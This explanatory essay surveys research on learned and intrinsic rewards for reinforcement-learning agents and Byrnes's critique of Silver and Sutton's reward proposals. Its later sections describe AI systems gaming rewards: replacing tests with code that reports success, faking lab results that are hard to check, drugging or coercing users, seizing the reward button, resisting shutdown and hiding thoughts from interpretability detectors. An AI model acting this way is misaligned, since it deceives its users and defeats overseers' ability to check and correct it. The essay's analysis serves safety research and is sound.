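Singh and colleagues could try nearly every reward because their candidates had only a few adjustable numbers. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* searches over programs instead. Each program has at most seven operations, which may include training a small neural network. Removing duplicates and programs that could never work left about 52,000 candidates. The researchers tried half of them in 13 days of GPU time, using the results so far to predict which to try next and stopping unpromising runs early.

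The winner, called FAST, was new and used only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the observation that followed. The network then also predicts the action from the observation before it, and the reward is large when the two predictions differ. The network is in effect learning to imitate the agent, so FAST roughly rewards the agent for reaching situations where it would behave differently.

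The search took place in one simple grid world and scored each program by the number of distinct squares its agent visited. Programs with clearly good scores in the grid also did well more than 90% of the time in each of two quite different tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum. With two simulated walking robots, the top programs did about as well as published curiosity methods. The programs encouraged exploration in general, which is useful in tasks that reward it. But the score counted every new square equally, so it did not favour programs that distinguish useful discoveries from trivial ones.

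The researchers also searched for the best way to combine curiosity with the task's own reward. When the curiosity reward i is small, the winning formula is roughly

(1 − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r,

where r is the task reward, t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. The agent begins with pure curiosity and ends with pure work. This makes sense for an agent with a known date of death, but an endless learner has no T. Even the laboratory robot, with its ten years, would be almost useless in the first year and uninterested in learning in the last.

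Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced trial and error with calculus. Their reward is a neural network that reads the agent's whole history and outputs a number at each step. The agent changes its policy weights θ in the direction that increases this reward. Because the new θ depends smoothly on the reward network's weights η, the chain rule shows how a small change in η would have affected the true score G later in life:

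dG/dη = (dG/dθ) × (dθ/dη).

Following this through every update in a lifetime would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues follow a limited number of updates and use a value function to estimate the score for the rest of the lifetime.

The learned rewards captured specific strategies. In a set of rooms with one hidden goal, the reward drew the agent to unvisited places until it found the goal, then stopped rewarding exploration. In a task with three objects, it led the agent to try the two whose value was uncertain, settle on the better one and avoid the third, which was never worth collecting. In another version, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent less committed to the object it preferred and quicker to adapt.

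These rewards also worked for agents that could move diagonally, agents whose direction controls were reversed, and agents with a different learning algorithm from the one used in the search. A competing method that transfers a ready-made policy did better when nothing had changed, but poorly when the controls were reversed. A reward specifies what to aim for, so it can still work when the agent moves differently. But these rewards also encoded facts about their small grid worlds, such as that there was only one goal and when the swap happened. They would presumably mislead the agent in a world where those facts were false.

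A third approach learns the reward without following the learner's updates. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train an outer agent, which watches a simulated robot arm and chooses its reward at every step. The outer agent learns to choose rewards after which the arm does well. It needs no access to the learner's internal workings, but it may get a noisier signal about which rewards helped.

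The arm had only 4,000 steps to learn each task. When it had to reach a point, close a door or press a button, it succeeded more often with the learned reward than with a detailed hand-written one, even in positions the outer agent had not seen in training. The researchers then trained the outer agent on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window, and tested it on five others, such as pulling a lever. The arm still improved, but its success rate was considerably lower than on the kinds of task used in training. Training the outer agent also required a detailed hand-written reward for every training task, so the designer can skip writing such rewards only for later tasks that resemble those.

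### Rewards that keep changing

All these searches finish before the agent starts work. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Richard Bailey, 2025) instead lets rewards change for as long as a population lasts. Its simulated creatures eat plants, reproduce and pick up objects, and each has a weight for how rewarding it finds each activity. A creature inherits these weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares the rewards it has collected with these expectations. If an activity has brought more reward than expected, it passes on a slightly higher weight for that activity, and if less, a slightly lower one. Only the penalty for pain stays fixed.

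Bailey tested this with coins that were rewarding but useless. Collecting them took time and energy away from eating and reproducing, and a steady supply of 50 or more every ten seconds always killed off a population with fixed rewards and a fixed policy. In the main experiment, the supply rose gradually past that level. No population with fixed rewards survived, even when the creatures kept learning and their genes evolved, because however well they learned, they were still rewarded for collecting coins. With changing rewards and no evolution of genes, 80% of populations survived a slower rise and 83% survived a faster one. In the survivors, the weight on coins had fallen from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04.

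The update rule alone doesn't favour good habits, since a mother who collects unusually many coins passes on a stronger taste for them. Selection corrects the population because heavy collectors leave fewer children, but this correction can fail. Every population died out when each coin carried a strong poison, and also when genes evolved alongside the rewards during the faster rise in coins.

The populations could adapt without anyone writing down a goal, which looks promising for an open-ended learner, but selection through death still favored rewards that kept creatures alive and reproducing. A designer has little reason to want a robot whose interests evolved to ensure its own survival. The method also needs a population large enough to withstand many deaths, which a laboratory with one robot doesn't have.

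### Searching for a sense of mathematical interest

Searching for rewards is easier in mathematics, because a computer can run an agent through thousands of short attempts at discovery. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which an agent develops a theory from a few starting definitions. The agent applies rules to what it already has. For example, one rule adds "there exists a z such that" to the statement y = x × z, which gives the concept "x divides y". Other rules form conjectures, which an automatic theorem prover tries to settle.

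Most sequences of rules lead to something dull, so the agent needs a way to judge which concepts to develop further. Tsoukalas and colleagues use a short Python program that scores each concept in the context of the theory so far. They rate each program by how many items its agent rediscovers from a list. The list for number theory has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and there is a 67-item list for a second subject, a number system with only 27 elements. The best program is the one whose agent rediscovers the most items, which is Singh and colleagues' formula with this count as the fitness function.

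The search starts with a population of scoring programs. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best and writes new ones, and the system tests the new ones by letting agents explore with them. These steps are an existing method called FunSearch. In the team's own version, EvoAbstract, the language model also picks out useful pieces of the successful programs every eight rounds and saves them in a library for later programs to use. The table shows the average number of listed items an agent found in a 60-second run.

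| How the agent scored concepts | Start: zero, successor, equality | Start: basic arithmetic | Start: 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

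The best hand-written measure favours concepts that take few steps to construct. It beat the average GPT-4o program from every starting point, perhaps because GPT-4o's programs tended to reward elaborate and well-connected concepts, which often led the agent away from the textbook. The smaller GPT-4o-mini produced much better programs when it was given feedback from actual discoveries. So a model's first attempt at measuring what is interesting can be poor even when the same kind of model can improve such a measure by trial and error.

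EvoAbstract's small lead on basic arithmetic means little, because its results there varied widely across only four runs. Its library helped early on, but later made it harder for the language model to come up with anything different. The library also makes the programs easier to read. For example, one saved piece compares how many examples and counterexamples a concept has, and another favours concepts built with a variety of rules.

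Agents that started from zero, the successor function and equality developed addition, multiplication and divisibility. Those that started from arithmetic reached powers and prime numbers. The agents found few of the listed conjectures, and even the best programs rated some concepts oddly. One rated equality so highly that the theory filled up with redundant or empty statements. Agents usually found prime numbers, which much of the textbook depends on, when the theory was already too large for them to do much with primes.

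The larger limitation is that a theorem earns nothing if it isn't in the textbook list, however important it is. The researchers are assuming that a taste that leads to known mathematics will also lead to valuable new mathematics. Their results can't show whether this is true, because they used the same list to guide the search and to compute the final scores. Still, unlike compression progress, the list reflects what people chose to teach.

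### Paying a teacher

In language-model self-play, one model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and both learn. The problem-writer's reward usually depends only on how often the solver succeeds. It gets nothing for problems that are always or never solved, and the most for problems of middling difficulty. This rewards learnability, and it has the same weakness as rewarding learning progress, because problems about trivia can also be of middling difficulty.

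Luke Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, measured the effect of this weakness over a long run. They wanted a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unsolved problem, a model called the Conjecturer writes an easier, related one, and the Solver makes eight attempts at it. The Conjecturer's reward is

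R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the Solver succeeds, but it is 0 for problems the Solver never solves and for the easiest 30% of the batch. A third model, the Guide, provides R_guide by scoring how relevant the new problem is to the unsolved one and how cleanly it is written. For example, a problem that the Solver proves in two of eight attempts has an R_solve of 0.75, and a Guide score of 0.2 would reduce its reward to 0.15.

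The researchers then removed parts of this system. When the Conjecturer saw no unsolved problems and earned only R_solve, it produced plenty of problems of suitable difficulty, but the Solver proved no more of the real ones than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning, so rewarding learnability alone did not help here. When the Conjecturer did see the unsolved problems but there was no Guide, the Solver did much better, though the new problems gradually degenerated until most of their conclusions were long strings of alternatives joined by "or", almost ten times the normal length. Such a statement is true if any one of its alternatives is, so it can look difficult without teaching much. This version gave the Solver far more problems to train on than the full system did, yet the Solver proved fewer of the real ones.

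Extrapolating from the training curves, the researchers estimated that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. That 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which such estimates varied. Showing the Conjecturer what it was supposed to help with therefore mattered more than judging the quality of its problems. The full system's 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more problems than a model almost a hundred times its size did with four attempts at each.

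Luke Bailey and colleagues partly wrote the Guide's scoring criteria by hand. They ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the problems, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The Guide also never learns, which they expect to limit progress on the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to score a problem highly if a solution to the real problem soon followed it.

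*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) bases the teacher's reward directly on the student's gains. According to *GASP* (2026), a related paper on teaching models to write code, this teacher writes questions, the student trains on them, and the teacher's reward depends on how much the student has improved on a set of hard real problems. The teacher's training uses those problems only to measure this improvement.

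Suppose a teacher could set exercises for the laboratory robot, and the real problem was to predict which cell cultures would fail. The robot might solve an exercise on the order of the coats in three of eight attempts, so a reward for learnability would be high. A reward for gains on the real problem would be zero, because the exercise would not make the robot better at predicting failures. For an exercise on spotting cloudy liquid, that second reward would be positive because the robot's predictions would improve, even if nobody had told the teacher why cloudiness matters.

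Rewarding the teacher for real gains requires the designer to train and test the student repeatedly, and *GASP* points out that the reward can be sparse or noisy when the real problems are extremely hard. If the robot needs two new skills before it can predict any failures, the teacher gets no reward for teaching the first one alone. A reward for learnability would at least keep the lessons going, but it couldn't distinguish the useful skill from the coats.

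*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to get a similar signal with less compute. It rewards the task-writer when training on a task pushes a model's weights in a similar direction to training on a set of reference problems. This avoids training a separate copy of the student on each task. In programming, the method led to higher average accuracy than a well-known self-play method. In Lean, the task-writer could see the reference proofs and learned to copy them, since a copy pushes the weights in the same direction as the original. An added weight for novelty reduced the copying, and the system then solved as many problems as a difficulty-based method had in 150 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

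### Copying how people learn

The discussion of Steven Byrnes's argument about imitation included a proposal to train the outer loop on a different objective, imitating how people learn rather than copying a finished expert. The designer would adjust the reward and update rule until months of experience changed the learner as they would change a person. A new technician soon stops noticing the compressor and starts asking why cultures fail. A learner that developed in the same way might pick up a sense of what is worth learning without anyone having to define it.

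Byrnes objects that nobody can tell where a long course of learning leads without running it. This rules out the version of the proposal in which a model with frozen weights reads records of people learning and predicts what they would do next. A version with an inner loop that updates the model's weights avoids the objection, but it takes more computation, because every trial of a new reward requires running the learner through a whole course of study and comparing it with a person at many points along the way.

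Suitable records would also be hard to find. Textbooks and papers mostly contain what people knew after learning it, and leave out the dead ends and the moments when someone lost interest. A robot that imitated people faithfully would also copy their mistakes, such as the reviewers' habit of preferring proposals that later disappointed. And once the robot started to learn things no person had learned, it would have nobody to imitate.

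### The problem moves up a level

In these studies, the researchers or the environment supplied an outer measure that was easy to compute: worms eaten, squares visited, populations that survived, textbook items found or theorems proved. The search then found inner rewards that raised this measure, sometimes in ways no designer would have thought of, but it could not correct the measure itself. If a laboratory scored its robots by the number of reports the staff approved, the search would favor the reward that produced the most approved reports, whether or not they were true. A designer could try to learn the outer measure too, but would then need something to score that, and eventually a person has to say what counts as a good result.

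Moving the problem up a level makes it easier in one respect, because an outer measure can be slow and use hindsight, whereas an inner reward has to guide the agent as it acts. A laboratory could decide after ten years that the week spent on humidity and the balance was worthwhile, even though nobody would have thought to reward it at the time. Whether user feedback could provide such a measure is a separate question.

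But the search needs many finished lifetimes to use hindsight, and the studies kept those lifetimes short by using simulations or quick proofs. To do the same for a laboratory, a designer would have to simulate many laboratories and decide in advance what could become useful in them. The learned reward might then fit those simulations, or one learning algorithm, better than it fits the real work. If none of the simulated laboratories ever introduced an assay that depended on accurate weighing, nothing would lead the search to a reward that made the robot study the balance.

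## Can outcomes in the world supply the reward?

Silver and Sutton would take the outer measure from an agent's users, who would tell it whether they liked the results. They would build the inner reward from quantities that the world already provides, such as heart rates, exam results, yields, error rates and profits. The agent would learn whatever helps it move those numbers.

The usual alternative is what Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether a language model's answer is good before anyone has acted on it. A model trained this way gets no reward for a strategy its raters fail to appreciate, so their judgement limits what it can learn. The study of research proposals gives this criticism some support, because experts' scores for a proposal barely predicted their scores for the finished project. People can still provide grounded rewards, but they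 have to report a consequence, such as how a cake tasted when they ate it, rather than guess it from the recipe.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more using a proof checker, and AlphaProof became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is an unusually reliable source of reward, and outcomes involving a cell culture or a customer are much harder to check.

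### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton take seriously the idea that one measured signal could be enough to make an agent broadly capable, because reaching even a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills. But users couldn't steer such an agent towards goals of their own. So they sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. Write s for the measured signals, u for what the user has asked for and said, and φ for the network's weights. The reward at each step is then

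r = R_φ(s, u).

They describe training as an optimisation on two levels. They give no formulas, but with π for the agent's policy and F for the user's feedback, it comes to this:

- lower level: π_φ = arg max over π of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯]
- upper level: φ* = arg max over φ of E[F(π_φ)]

The lower level runs all the time without anyone's attention, and the upper level needs only occasional feedback, so Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning. This is the same structure as Singh and colleagues' optimal reward, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness, except that nobody discards agents and starts again. The network's weights change while a single agent goes on learning, so in practice neither level ever reaches its maximum.

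In their fitness example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and the network returns some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Suppose it gives 0.5 points per thousand daily steps, 1 point per hour of sleep and 1 point for each beat per minute that the resting heart rate falls. One plan gets the user to 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, and another to 8,000 steps and 7.5 hours. Both lower the heart rate by 3 beats per minute. The first plan earns 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 points and the second 4 + 7.5 + 3 = 14.5, so the agent pushes the user to walk more. After a few weeks, the user complains of being exhausted. The user doesn't need to know the right weights, because the upper level responds to the complaint by cutting the reward for a thousand steps to 0.2 points. The totals become 11.4 and 12.1, and the agent recommends the second plan instead.

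In their other example, a user wants to learn Spanish and the reward is an exam result. Exams are rare, so the agent has to rely on its value function between them. The agent might learn that this user forgets verbs within a week or studies badly after dinner. If the user passes but can't order a meal in Madrid, a complaint could lead the network to add a signal for how long the user can keep up a conversation.

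### What happens to noise and trivia

A reward of this kind deals with noise almost as a side effect. The agent earns nothing for surprise or for better predictions, so static on a television and a table of random bits both pay zero. Suppose the laboratory robot's reward is the number of cell cultures, out of 40, that are still alive on Friday. For the robot, knowing a fact k is then worth

(expected reward when acting with k) − (expected reward when acting without k).

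If the robot saves 4 more cultures a week after learning that the liquid turns cloudy before a culture fails, that lesson is worth 4 a week in reward. Learning the order of the coats is worth nothing because it changes none of the robot's actions. Learning the pitch of the compressor is also worth nothing, unless the pitch turns out to give a day's warning of a breakdown. Nobody has to calculate these differences, because the robot collects its reward and temporal difference learning reinforces whatever led to it. The two laboratories with identical robots are also no longer a problem, since the yeast laboratory and the freezer laboratory would measure different outcomes.

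However, a measured consequence can itself be trivial. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes and visits, and an agent rewarded for likes will learn what attracts attention. The robot also can't tell what a lesson is worth until it has learned it, so the reward gives it no particular reason to start listening to the compressor. The week spent on humidity and the balance would still earn nothing. And once 39 of the 40 cultures survive every week, the robot has almost nothing left to earn by learning more. Silver and Sutton expect better methods of exploration, but the reward they sketch has no term for learning itself.

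### Gaming the signals

The robot could also raise Friday's count by adding dye that makes dead cells look alive. This would be specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. In a well-known case, a program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners got a high score by spinning in circles without finishing the race. Similarly, a program rewarded for passing software tests can replace the tests with a line of code that always reports success.

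Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, applied this idea to Silver and Sutton's examples. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it measures sleep as hours unconscious, the agent can drug the user. A very capable agent could force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, and prevent anyone from switching it off. For a five-year Spanish course, it could bribe the examiner, or make copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world in case the money was useful.

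These examples can seem silly because a human personal trainer with a bonus for steps would not do most of them. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which make kindness and following norms rewarding for their own sake in nearly all people. Language models pick up much of the same behaviour from human text. An agent that gets its behaviour from reinforcement learning on heart rates and exam results has neither the drives nor the text to learn from. It can learn exactly what its user wants and fears, but nothing in the reward makes it care about those things except as a means to a better score. Today's leading agents started as language models, so the argument applies to them only to the extent that later reinforcement learning has overridden what they learned from human text.

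The danger also depends on how capable the agent is. A flawed reward works well enough if the agent can't exploit the flaws, and a present-day fitness app can't imprison anyone. But Silver and Sutton want agents that find strategies no human would think of and pursue them for years, and such agents are more likely to find the flaws. Byrnes points out that some of Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind regard strategies people can't understand as a danger to avoid. They work on a method called MONA, which limits long-term planning. A reward that covers only the next hour would remove most of the motive to seize money or power, but the agent then couldn't plan a five-year course in Spanish. Byrnes wishes long-term goals weren't necessary for general intelligence, but he thinks they probably are.

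A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that an agent could become so capable while its reward was still easy to game. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength in games where cheating was practically impossible. In messier settings, an agent might learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, instead of learning to do real research. Developers would then have to solve specification gaming to make any further progress. As evidence, the commenter cited the dishonest behaviour of two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Byrnes expected companies to fix such faults with ordinary methods, because users notice them and complain, but he thought the faults that users don't notice would remain.

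### Can user feedback correct the reward?

Silver has an answer to the objection that agents will exploit bad measurements. On Google DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, he discussed the story of a machine that is asked to make as many paperclips as possible and paves over the world with them. In his design, the overall goal would be human well-being. As soon as the paperclips caused distress, people would signal it, and the system would switch to a different combination of measurements. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and he and Sutton also write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

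Byrnes replies that a program can't receive distress itself as an input, only signals of it, such as a button press, a facial expression or a written complaint. If the reward depends on those signals, the agent can get more reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing them so that they show less distress. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could treat user feedback as the only true reward and everything else as a means to it. This simplifies the goal but doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because the agent would have even more reason to control the feedback.

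One reader found the forced feedback unrealistic because an agent whose values are still forming is too weak to force anyone and would get bad feedback for trying. The reader thought the agent was more likely to acquire a strange stand-in for approval, or to learn to propose plans that people merely find convincing. Byrnes replied that a good learner can revise what it learned early. AlphaZero presumably learned early on that losing its queen was bad, but it still discovered when to sacrifice the queen. Humans 100,000 years ago had no ice cream or video games, but their descendants invented both, which strongly trigger innate rewards. By analogy, an agent that gets better at finding reward should eventually find the ways of getting it that were once out of reach.

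The reader's milder prediction is the more pressing one for a laboratory, because a robot can corrupt its feedback without threatening anyone, just by writing cheerful reports. The reward network is another weakness. It learns from a small number of ratings, so it will sometimes be wrong about situations nobody rated. Byrnes mentions a failure of this kind in language models. If developers train a model to get high scores from a network that imitates human ratings, and remove the penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour, the model can end up printing the same word over and over. Anyone would notice that failure, but an agent that fooled the network with fluent writing would be harder to catch.

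The strongest argument for user feedback is that people can wait before giving it. In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes himself proposed that the developer give the user a reward button and ask them not to press it until they are sure they won't regret it. If the user regrets pressing it anyway, an undo option could reverse any changes to the agent's weights. A user who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars can check the bank account, wait and investigate before pressing the button. The user doesn't have to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

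Waiting would have helped the experts who liked research proposals that later disappointed, and it resembles Patel's idea of rating a whole week's work. It might also let a laboratory reward the week spent on the balance, if an assay came to depend on it. But waiting makes rewards rare. After a year, the robot would have to work out which of a million actions had earned the button press. Byrnes accepts this drawback because he expects any generally intelligent agent to be able to learn from rare rewards.

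The commenter who raised AlphaZero objected that most of the value of automation comes from removing people from the process. An agent that depends on human grading may also never get far beyond what its graders can assess. Byrnes thinks delayed feedback would be good enough to make money, but that the agent will learn to convince people that it succeeded where they can't tell success from failure even in hindsight. His example is AI safety research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct. He also thinks a sufficiently capable agent will eventually take control of the button.

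Much of a laboratory robot's useful learning is probably unaffected by the first limit, because whether the cultures survive soon reveals a bad protocol. The difficult cases are results that nobody plans to repeat, which are also where a robot could most easily get undeserved praise.

### Choosing among bad rewards

The two-level design was meant to help by making the reward adjustable. In Byrnes's version, two buttons marked good and bad train a small learning system inside the reward function. That system chooses weights for 100 measurements, such as the user's body mass index, the company's profits and the number of likes on Facebook. Byrnes warns that if every combination of weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a better way of choosing among them won't help.

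This argument is valid, but it rests on a very strong assumption. In the fitness example above, both sets of weights could be gamed, yet one was still clearly better for the user. Choosing between gameable rewards therefore matters a lot when the agent can't overpower anybody. Byrnes agrees that developers can keep correcting a reward by trial and error for a while, but expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the corrections and plan around them. His claim that every option is bad is therefore about very capable agents. He supports it by showing how such an agent could game each reward suggested so far, which doesn't prove that it could game every possible reward.

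Two readers of his later work suggested ways out. One would keep the measurements but make the agent averse to risk. Instead of maximising its total payment w, the agent would maximise

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets how cautious it is. This function never exceeds 1, however large the payment. With α = 1, a certain payment of 3 is worth 0.95. A rebellion with a 90% chance of unlimited wealth and a 10% chance of nothing is worth at most 0.90, so the agent prefers the modest payment. The reader, who drew on work by the philosopher William MacAskill, thought this would make reward hacking impossible. That goes too far. It would discourage large gambles, but a tracker on a paint shaker involves hardly any risk and still earns more than an honest walk. The robot would have less reason to take over the laboratory and as much reason as before to dye the cells.

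The other reader proposed treating the reward signal as evidence of what is valuable, rather than as the valuable thing itself. An agent that is unsure how far to trust its signals has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because it might later learn that it was wrong. This would also help with the paint shaker, since steps recorded on a shaken tracker are no evidence that anyone is fitter. But for the agent to treat steps as evidence of fitness, somebody would have to program it with an idea of fitness, which is most of the original problem.

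### When the agent learns a different goal

A perfect reward function could still produce an agent with the wrong goal. The agent gets no reward from a plan until it tries it, so it judges plans with a value function learned from past rewards. It can therefore learn a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes gives the example of a person who has never taken a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would respond very strongly to the drug, but the person's value function was learned without it, and the person refuses because addiction sounds awful. Some people who are already addicted take medicines such as naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, and so change their own reward to match their values.

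Refusing the drug is good from the person's point of view. A programmer who wrote the reward function would see it differently, because the agent is avoiding what the reward favours and may even change the reward. The programmer can then no longer predict what the agent will do by reading the code.

In an agent that never stops learning, most such errors correct themselves. If the robot wrongly expects a new technique to save cultures, it tries the technique, the cultures die, and the value function changes. Byrnes names two exceptions. The first is an irreversible action, such as copying itself to another computer or rewriting its reward, where the correction comes too late. The second is a situation that the agent deliberately avoids, so the correction never comes. The second exception matters a great deal for lifelong learning, because a robot that had a few bad weeks with a new microscope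 might value it at close to zero and never touch it again. The robot would have stopped learning even though the reward function was right and the reward for mastering the microscope would have been high.

Goal misgeneralisation can also protect against one kind of reward gaming. If an agent gets its reward when somebody presses a red button, Byrnes expects it to want control of the button, but not necessarily to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it. By the agent's current values, the short circuit would wreck what it cares about. But if it ever tried the short circuit, its values would change and it would want to repeat it. One commenter thought this protection was too delicate to rely on, since a slightly more intelligent agent might see that the button only matters because of the wire. Byrnes replied that understanding how addictive drugs work doesn't make a person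 addicted to them.

The same commenter asked why a mathematician would refuse a pill that gave them the feeling of having proved a famous conjecture. Byrnes replied that people are born with rewards for satisfying their curiosity and for being admired, and that a proof provides both. The conjecture itself, he said, was never the reward. He guessed that the mathematician would gladly take a pill that led to another important discovery, but would refuse one that only created a false memory. If he is right, a general reward for curiosity can lead to a lasting interest in one problem. It could just as easily have led to crossword puzzles, which Byrnes describes as a way of gaming that reward.

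### Sutton's position and Silver's company

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within a day or so, and Byrnes answered him there. They disagree about more than reward functions. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes objects that Silver and Sutton's paper itself makes many predictions about such systems by reasoning about their algorithms, and that one can predict their motives in the same way. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton told a conference in September 2025 that some people and organisations stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Anyone who accepts that will be less troubled by a reward that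 stops tracking its users' wishes, but for a laboratory that wants its robot to learn useful things, such a reward would be a failure.

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London (Fortune, 2026). By September, the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion and had taken on six "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). It aims to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, through reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh, who will lead the reinforcement learning work, co-wrote the study of learned intrinsic rewards that replaced trial and error with calculus. In 2025 he was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

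Kahn's report covers the company's people, money and general method, but not what its agents will be rewarded for or how anyone will check that the reward is safe. The company confirmed the hires and declined to comment further. Silver's 2025 paper with Sutton may therefore still be the best guide to his thinking about rewards, though the company's research team could easily have changed its approach since then.

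### Rewarding what the agent thinks

Byrnes wants researchers to consider a different kind of reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because a program can only punish the lies it detects, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one.

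Suppose the laboratory robot earns 1 point for a result that looks good, loses 3 if somebody discovers that it made the result up, and earns nothing for reporting a failure honestly. If the biologists catch one made-up result in five, each one earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, which is more than an honest failure earns. Raising the penalty to 5 points lowers the average to −0.2. But if the biologists catch only one in twenty of the made-up results that are harder to check, each of those still earns an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7 points. The robot therefore learns to make up only the results that are hard to check.

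Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. A reward that also depended on what the robot was thinking could in principle penalise the intention to deceive, whether or not anybody found out. Nearly all rewards in the research literature are behaviorist, and curiosity is his main example of an exception. A reward for surprise depends on the agent's predictions, because the same sight can surprise one robot and not another. So rewards for learning already do part of what Byrnes wants, although they depend only on what the agent expects and not on what it intends.

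He thinks the human brain goes much further. A person can feel bad because a faraway friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing them. In his account, the brain has built-in detectors for faces, voices and human touch. When a person is present, these detectors train a second system to recognise people, and it also comes to respond to thoughts about them. When nobody is there, the second system keeps responding but stops learning. As a result, thinking about an absent friend's pain still hurts, and the brain never learns from the friend's absence that the pain doesn't matter.

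An ordinary reward has no such protection. If an agent benefits from secretly breaking a rule, its values shift a little towards secret rule-breaking, and they keep shifting for as long as it gets away with it. Byrnes sees a problem whether or not this adjustment is stopped. If the values adjust until they fit the reward exactly, the agent will exploit every error in the reward. If the adjustment stops early, the values stay however they happened to be at that point, and no one can be sure how they will apply to new situations. He guesses that the brain handles this by stopping only some adjustments, at some moments, but says the theory still needs a lot of experimental evidence.

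For the laboratory robot, a reward of this kind might depend on whether the robot believes a biologist now understands something she didn't before. That would track usefulness much more closely than a good mark on a report, because the robot couldn't earn the reward with a report it knew to be empty. The reward would still go wrong if the robot overestimated how much it had helped.

### Can an agent learn to hide its thoughts?

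The standard objection to rewarding an agent based on a reading of its thoughts is that the agent will learn to think in ways the reader can't detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's version: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" because developers need the same interpretability tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. Byrnes agrees with them about language models, where a single training process can alter everything, including the internal patterns that the tools read.

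His answer is to train beliefs and desires separately. In his simplified picture, the agent's beliefs are a list of numbers b, and its desire for a plan is a weighted sum of them, w·b. Prediction errors train the beliefs, and rewards train only the weights w. A detector that reads b can then influence the reward without the reward directly altering b. For example, the robot could learn to dislike deceptive plans, but the training wouldn't rewrite its idea of deception into a form the detector misses.

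A week later, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the robot's beliefs already contain two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that happens not to. If the robot tries the second plan by chance and gains from it, the reward will make it favour that plan. The reward may also lead it to the second plan gradually, through plans that set off the detector a little less each time. Byrnes still considers the design less hopeless than the same technique in a language model, since the reward can't directly create an undetectable plan.

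An agent can also influence its beliefs indirectly, by choosing where to direct its attention. Byrnes suggests that some people who find certain social reactions overwhelming learn to avoid whatever triggers them, while still understanding what others feel. He told a commenter that the mechanism isn't very robust even in humans. Similar avoidance could hinder an endless learner. A robot that lost reward whenever it believed an experiment had failed might stop checking its experiments, and it would then learn less than a robot with no such reward.

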